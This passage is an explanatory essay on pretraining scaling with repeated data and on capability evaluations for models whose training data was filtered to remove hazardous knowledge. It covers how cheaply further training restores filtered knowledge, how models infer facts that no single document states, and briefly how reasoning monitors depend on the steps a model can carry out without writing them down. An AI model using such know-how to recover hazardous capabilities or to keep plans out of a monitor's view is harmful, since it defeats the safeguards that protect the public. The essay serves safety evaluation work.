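Some loss would also remain with any amount of text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Kim and colleagues' curves put the loss with unlimited text between 1.89 and 1.96 for all three recipes they compared. They fitted those curves to only four amounts of text, none larger than 1.6 billion tokens, so the similar values are weak evidence that the recipes would reach the same final loss.

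### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training

Several scaling laws from 2026 describe how loss depends on both new text and repeated text. In Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the formula is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

This is the formula that Merrill and colleagues used, with an added term for reused text. N is again the number of parameters and D the number of new tokens. D′ is the number of extra tokens that come from repeating or paraphrasing the original text, and η is what each of them is worth compared with a new one. If r is the number of extra passes, the value of all the repetition, measured in passes of new text, is

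R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

R is the limit on how much new text the extra passes can be worth, and it depends on the size of the network and the amount of text. If R is 4, four extra passes are worth about 2.5 passes of new text, twelve are worth 3.8, and no number of extra passes is worth more than 4.

Qin and colleagues use this to divide training into three regimes:

- Training is compute-bound when more training on the same text would still lower the loss.
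- It is data-bound when repetition has reached its ceiling and only new text would help.
- It is model-bound when neither more training nor more text would help, and only a larger network would.

They fitted the law to networks with 14 million to 600 million parameters. Fitted to only the two smallest sizes, it still predicted the losses of networks up to 20 times larger reasonably well. In their results, the most a network can gain from repeated text falls as networks get larger and as the amount of text per parameter grows, so large networks with plenty of text gain little from extra passes.

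Under this law, repeating data can stop helping but can never do harm, so the law cannot explain why Kim and colleagues saw loss rise after too many passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting that grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the network. It reports that strong weight decay reduces overfitting by about 70%.

Min describes most pretraining, the main stage of training on general text, as a single pass through a large collection, limited by computation. Qin and colleagues define the region between the limit for a single pass and the limit for endless reuse as compute-bound, and they place modern pretraining there. Today's large models are therefore mostly compute-bound, meaning that more training on the same text would still improve them. This is a judgment about usual practice, not a measurement of particular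 models.

Some smaller models are an exception. Developers often train them on far more text than would make the most efficient use of computation, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for the most efficient use. In Qin and colleagues' fitted law, for a network with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, limited size adds about 0.58 to the loss and limited text adds about 0.55. With 2 trillion tokens, the loss due to limited text falls to about 0.07, so the network is close to model-bound. That calculation extends the law well beyond the amounts of text used to fit it.

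How far large models are from the data-bound regime is much less certain. Under Qin and colleagues' law, the best number of passes over the data is about four for a network with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger networks or more text. Min's curves give about 214 passes for a network with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Both are large extrapolations, and Min presents the second only as an illustration. Batch size may explain part of the disagreement, since Qin and colleagues always used batches of 512 sequences, and Min found that smaller batches make many more passes worthwhile.

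Training with small batches also takes longer, because each adjustment can't start until the one before it is finished. Min estimates that the 214 passes would take about 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs. Adding GPUs to process larger batches would shorten the training but could raise the loss. So even a developer with unlimited GPUs may not have enough time to get the most from its text.

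## What learnability results can contribute to capability evaluations

Developers can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a language model by removing documents about it from the training text. An ideal learner might still infer the missing knowledge from what remains, much as Chater's learner infers a rule of grammar that no sentence states. Whether trained models do the same matters for capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do and help developers and governments decide how to train, release or guard it. The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further.

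### Models that never read the hazardous documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which was 8% to 10% of all documents.

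The researchers then asked questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the model never saw the choices side by side, and the researchers checked which one it gave the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on each of these tests:

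| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazard-related biology, choices scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model does no better than guessing when the choices are scored separately, but in multiple choice it keeps 58% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. That remaining lead may not reflect knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, scores often rose, although such documents should not teach correct facts. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

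The filtered models could still use hazardous knowledge when someone supplied it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the right abstract. Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But no safeguard worked when the researchers combined further training with abstracts in the prompt.

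Further training alone worked slowly. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on safeguards added afterwards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of this length costs less than $100 for someone who already has the papers. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the papers to be the harder part, and cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the collection of datasets and tests they drew on.

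They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic speech, which a model can show without any particular knowledge.

### How the measure changes the result

Later studies disagree about how much filtering achieves, partly because they measure different things. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained networks with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method hid individual medical tokens rather than dropping whole documents. The largest network filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered network trained with 1/7000 of the computation. In efficient training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the network's size, so computation grows with the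 square of that size. The equivalent unfiltered network would therefore have about 21 million parameters, which is smaller than any they trained, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Dropping whole documents gave a ratio of about 1/30, equivalent to a network of about 330 million parameters.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents, then measured how much further training it took to undo the filter. A network with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data. That is roughly one book, while the filter had removed a fifth of a collection of billions of tokens. One book cannot teach that much medicine, so the network probably caught up mainly by adapting to the vocabulary and style of medical papers. A test of medical facts might have shown a much slower recovery, which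 may partly explain why filtering looks fragile here but durable in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

Glarou and Jaggi added a second safeguard. At regular intervals during the original training, they adjusted the network to worsen its predictions of medical documents. The filtered network then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which predict missing parts of a protein much as other language models predict words. They filtered virus proteins out of the training data and compared the resulting models with unfiltered ones, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's predictions about mutations in virus proteins correlated with laboratory measurements. As Rathi and Radford had found for medicine, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, but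 the filtered models improved too. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, so the filtered models got about 36% of the benefit of greater size, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%.

Proteins from other organisms evidently carry some information about viral proteins. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of whether a mutated protein stays stable less than predictions of how well the virus functions. This would make sense if stability depends mostly on physics that all proteins share. "Filtering becomes more effective with scale" therefore means that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens, and a larger filtered model can still be more capable than a smaller one. Restoring the largest model's lost performance cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

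Filters also make mistakes, and a few missed passages can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describe an alternative where developers confine the unwanted knowledge to a designated part of the network and then delete that part. Both report that this removes the knowledge better than filtering does when some labels are wrong or missing. In the first paper, unlabeled hazardous examples still changed mostly the designated part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers filtering effective against some capabilities but lists cost, errors and lower-quality training data as problems.

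Even with better labels, we would still not know what a model can infer from documents that a filter correctly kept. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question for practical settings.

### Facts that no training document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed that a language model can, in principle, infer a fact from clues spread across its training data. They replaced the names of five cities with codes, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short exchanges for each city. Each exchange gave only the distance or direction to a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. The model then did better than a baseline at naming the country, the city and the local food, with none of these exchanges in the prompt and no written reasoning.

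An ideal learner with a map would need far less data, because three exact distances are normally enough to locate a point on the globe. The distances in the experiment were slightly inaccurate, so the ideal learner would need a few more, but probably far fewer than 5,000. Another task was a small version of the parity puzzle. The model saw whether sums of hidden bits were odd or even and then had to state individual bits, and it again beat the baseline.

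Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions they tried to teach it in this way, though GPT-4 did better on the tasks they gave both models. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the exchanges in its prompt than after training on thousands of them. So if a model fails when given scattered hints in a prompt, an evaluator can't conclude that training it on such hints is safe.

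Later experiments tested other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that language models can infer the behavior they are being trained to display and describe it when asked. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about invented people. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Although the models recalled each fact perfectly, they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. They usually succeeded when they could write out their reasoning.

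The models also succeeded without written reasoning when both facts had appeared in the same document, or when one was a real fact from their original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. Balesni and colleagues warn that an artificial experiment can produce an apparent limit. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) cites 2025 work by Ryan Greenblatt in which recent models combined two or three separate facts without written reasoning. Evans adds that researchers often can't be sure whether a model inferred an answer or had memorized it.

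These experiments are a weak guide to what a model could still learn from filtered training data. Treutlein and colleagues gave the model thousands of examples about a few hidden facts, while the hints in an ordinary training collection are fewer, less uniform and mixed with billions of unrelated sentences. But the experiments do show that the lack of a document stating a fact is a poor reason to conclude that a model doesn't know it.

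### What an evaluator may conclude

Results about learning differ in what they let an evaluator conclude about a particular model. Most leave something to measure, usually with better elicitation (the prompting, tools, extra reasoning or further training that brings out a model's best performance).

| Result | What an evaluator may conclude | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal learner could infer the knowledge from the training data | It is worth testing for. The model may or may not have it | The trained model's performance with strong elicitation |
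| No learner could infer it from the training data | The model lacks it, if the data, tools, prior knowledge and measure of success match the theorem | Leaks in the data, and performance with tools and documents |
| No efficient learner could infer it, given a cryptographic assumption | The same, for as long as the assumption stands | Leaks and shortcuts as well as direct attempts |
| No efficient learner can learn every task in some broad class | Nothing about one particular task | Performance on that task |
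| The architecture cannot compute the answer in one pass | Immediate answers will fail on long enough inputs | Performance with long reasoning and tools |
| Some setting of the parameters computes the answer | The design does not rule it out, but training may not find it | The trained model's performance, also after further training |
| The model failed a test | This elicitation did not bring the capability out | Performance with other prompts, tools and training |

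A secret key shows why the four conditions in the second row matter. Suppose a bank picks a random 128-bit key and never publishes it. No learner, however powerful, can guess the key from public text with a probability above 1 in 2^128. But the data would no longer match the theorem if an employee had once pasted the key into a forum, and the tools would not match if the model could run commands on the bank's computers. The model could have prior knowledge of the key if its developers used text written by another model that had access to it. The measure of success would differ if an attacker needed only the first 90 bits and could find the rest by trial and error.

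Hazardous scientific knowledge is much harder to rule out than a random key. Textbooks on permitted subjects carry some information about forbidden ones, because the same natural laws apply to both. No known theorem separates the two for biology. A developer could estimate how much structure the filtered text contains, for example by measuring its epiplexity, but Finzi and colleagues caution that this quantity does not depend on which task the structure is useful for. Two collections with the same epiplexity could differ completely in what a model could learn from them about pathogens.

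Limits on what a model can compute in a single pass no longer apply once it can write down intermediate steps, but they could still matter to a developer that monitors the model's written reasoning. If a harmful plan requires more steps than the model can carry out in one pass, the model has to write some of them down, where a monitor could see them. This argument depends on how many steps the model can do without writing them down, and Balesni and colleagues found that this varies with how the model learned the facts.

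### Arguments that a model lacks a capability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. One kind argues from inability, on the grounds that the model could not do the harmful thing even if someone wanted it to. An argument of this kind has to establish four things:

1. A particular harm would require particular abilities from the model.
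2. A model with those abilities would pass a particular test.
3. The model fails the test, although the evaluators tried hard to elicit success.
4. Nobody with access to the model could elicit much more than the evaluators did.

The second claim means that failing an easy test can be better evidence of inability than failing a hard one. A model that fails a very difficult exam may still know enough to be dangerous, but one that can't answer basic questions that any competent attacker could answer probably can't plan an attack.

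The fourth claim is the hardest to support, especially for open-weight models, because users can train them on anything. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers arguing that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a capability is absent rather than hidden. But if the model passes the test after further training, an evaluator still has to work out whether it learned the relevant knowledge from that training or already had it.

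A theorem can help with that distinction. In the parity puzzle with 20 positions, each example carries at most one bit of information. After five examples, at least 2^15, or 32,768, subsets remain equally probable to a learner that started with no information about the answer, so it has at most a 1 in 32,768 chance of naming the right one. If a model names the right subset after training on only five examples, it almost certainly had most of the answer already. The calculation applies to every learner because it assumes nothing about the model's design or training.

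For real subjects, evaluators can only approximate this calculation, but they can compare the amount of training text with the amount of knowledge that appears. If a few pages of chemistry restored detailed answers on topics not covered in those pages, the model must already have known those topics or been able to infer them. If restoring the answers took hundreds of millions of tokens on the same topics, the model probably learned a large part of what it now knows from that training.

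A theorem could also support the fourth claim directly, as one does for the bank's key, since no prompt can extract information the model never had. But for most harms, developers will have to rely on tests and on estimates of attackers' resources.

### Stating the budget and the date

A claim that a model can't do a task should state how much reasoning, which tools, how many attempts and how much further training the evaluators allowed. The same model may fail when it must answer at once, succeed when it can reason for an hour, and succeed more often when it can also search the web or make a thousand attempts.

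It should also state a date, because new models are quickly becoming more capable. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's 2026 update implies that this time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months.

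At that rate, the time horizon more than triples in six months. METR had earlier estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold in a year. A safety plan based on the earlier estimate would have allowed far too much time between evaluations. Progress may be slower outside software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

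These rates describe successive models. The parameters of a published model don't change, so an old evaluation of it doesn't become wrong in the same way. It can still go out of date, because users may find better prompts, connect the model to better tools or train it more cheaply. An evaluation of a filtered model also assumes that the removed documents are hard to obtain, and someone may publish them later.

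Evaluators can run out of tasks hard enough to measure a model's ability. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks, and as a result METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. An evaluator could not have determined from that result whether the model could do two days of skilled work.

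### Whether direct testing makes the theory unnecessary

An evaluator could object that this theory is unnecessary because anyone with access to a model can test it. Theorems about transformers have a mixed record as forecasts, particularly when they imply that a task should be easy. O'Brien and colleagues learned a great deal about filtering by training models with and without the filtered documents, and no theorem could have given them those models' scores. Theoretical results can also mislead by making a claim about a model seem proven when the theorem does not describe that model.

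Capability evaluations should rely mainly on tests, but a failed test shows only that one way of asking did not work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could extract. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, a tester who asked only for immediate answers would have concluded that the models could not combine two facts they had just learned. The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, so the tester would have had no sign that this conclusion was wrong.

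Theory suggests which conditions to change before concluding from a failed test that a model lacks a capability. Limits on what a transformer can do in one pass are a reason to allow written reasoning, and limits on memory are a reason to supply notes or a database. If the training data contains the information and the model still fails, a different training method might succeed, as it did in the experiments that got more from a fixed amount of text. Theory can make a search for hidden capabilities more thorough, but it can't prove that the search is complete, because it can't show how much a particular set of tests has missed.

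### A hypothetical evaluation

Suppose a developer removes every document it can find about a dangerous industrial process from a model's training data, then plans to publish the model's parameters. The process works only if four settings are all correct, and the developer wants to claim that the model can't supply them.

The evaluators first make the claim specific enough to test: "A person without training in the field who has this model, $1,000 of computing and one week will not obtain all four values."

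Next, specialists read the documents that the filter kept. From texts about harmless processes, they can narrow three of the settings to two plausible values each. They find nothing about the fourth, which could have any of ten values. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 80 combinations. If all are equally probable, an ideal learner with only these documents would have a 1 in 80 chance of picking the right one. The developer can no longer say that the data contain no useful information, but no one yet knows whether the model has extracted it.

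The limit of 1 in 80 applies only to a learner that can't check its guesses. With a simulator that reports whether a whole combination works, 79 trials are always enough to identify the right one. If the simulator reports on each setting separately, 12 trials are enough, one for each of the first three settings and nine for the last. The evaluators therefore have to find out whether such a simulator is publicly available.

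Evaluators also need to know whether their methods would detect knowledge the model had inferred. To test this, they train a copy of the model on scattered hints about an invented process whose settings they chose, much as Treutlein and colleagues did with City 50337. If the copy has learned to use those settings in some tasks but the evaluators' questions don't elicit them, the original model's failure on the real process is only weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

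The evaluators then ask 200 questions about settings for this process and closely related ones. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing scores 10%. They compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical model that read everything. Suppose these are the scores:

| Condition | Filtered model | Unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 11% | 46% |
| Long written reasoning | 23% | 58% |
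| Long reasoning and web search | 61% | 66% |
| Long reasoning after further training on the removed documents | 50% | 60% |

If the evaluators had tested only immediate answers, they would have found nothing, since a score of 11% on 200 questions could easily be luck. A score of 23% is too high to be luck, so the model can work out some of the settings from what it read about other subjects. With web search, it scores nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

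As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a model adds little danger if its users could find the same information themselves. The evaluators therefore give volunteers the same questions and a search engine, without the model. If the volunteers score 58%, the model hardly helps, but if they score 20%, it helps a great deal, even though the filter removed everything it was supposed to remove.

Suppose the volunteers score 20%. Anyone who downloads the model can connect it to a search engine, so the developer can't justify an open release by arguing that the model lacks the capability. The developer could make a narrower argument for a version that runs on the developer's own servers without search or further training. If this version never produces all four values in 300 independent attempts with long reasoning, then with 95% confidence its chance of success per attempt is below about 1% for the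 same prompt and settings.

Even a 1% success rate per attempt may be too high, because a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, though the user would still have to recognize which attempt was right. The developer can limit the number of attempts each user gets, or the evaluators can run more attempts in testing. To show that the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 1%, the evaluators need to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 attempts without a success.
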